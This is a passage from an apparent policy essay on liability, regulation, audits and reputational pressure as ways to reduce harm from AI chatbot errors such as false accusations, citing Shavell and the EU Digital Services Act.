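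Liability is hardest on small deployers. A checking system with a fixed cost of $100,000 adds $0.0001 to each answer for a company that provides a billion answers, but $1 for a business that provides 100,000. The small business may also lack insurance and have little chance of recovering its losses from the developer. It can protect itself by limiting its bot to its own products and prices, and a court should not expect a corner shop to test a model as thoroughly as Google does. If small businesses still cannot manage the risk, that is a reason to make developers share it rather than leave victims to pay.

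A higher standard of care may also discourage companies from offering specialised tools. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that large developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building AI agents for particular fields if courts held those agents to such a standard. The refusal example shows a similar risk for answers about people. A negligence rule reduces this risk, because a company that runs the required check does not pay for the errors that remain. If 10 per cent of victims won, the company would need to earn more than $0.02 an answer to keep answering under strict liability, but only $0.01 under negligence. It would still stop giving answers that earn less than $0.01.

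Many errors have no plaintiff. A wrong election date in an AI summary could cause thousands of people to miss the vote, but few could prove that the summary was the reason. Bad health advice may harm many people, each too slightly to sue. Higher damages for defamation would give companies no reason to prevent these errors, and might lead them to move staff from checking health answers to checking accusations.

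### Regulation, audits and reputation

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that liability works better than safety regulation when companies know more than regulators about the risks of their products. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or when victims are unlikely to sue. Developers and large deployers of AI know far more about their systems than any regulator, which favours liability, but few victims sue and some deployers could not pay, which favours regulation.

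A regulator can also act on errors that have no individual victim. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest search engines must assess the risks their services pose to society and pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover, a much greater threat to Google than the Munich court's €250,000. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google, Microsoft and other companies how they were managing the risks of generative AI, including hallucinations. However, these duties concern broad risks, so a company could satisfy an auditor and still falsely report that a particular dentist had been convicted.

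Reputational pressure works fastest, as Apple's suspension and the withdrawal of Gemma suggest, but it protects customers better than other people. Customers who keep getting wrong answers can switch to another chatbot, but a man whom the chatbot falsely accuses has no business to take elsewhere, and its users may never learn that the accusation was false. Journalists also lose interest. The Gemma withdrawal was prominent news in November 2025, but Google was able to bring the models back five months later without explaining what it had changed.

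Audits could make reputation and liability more effective by measuring how often each system falsely accuses people. Customers could compare products, and claimants could cite a competitor's lower rate as evidence that a safer design was feasible. For the same reason, a company's lawyers might prefer not to know its own rate. A regulator could remove the advantage of not knowing by requiring every large deployer to run the same test and publish its score.
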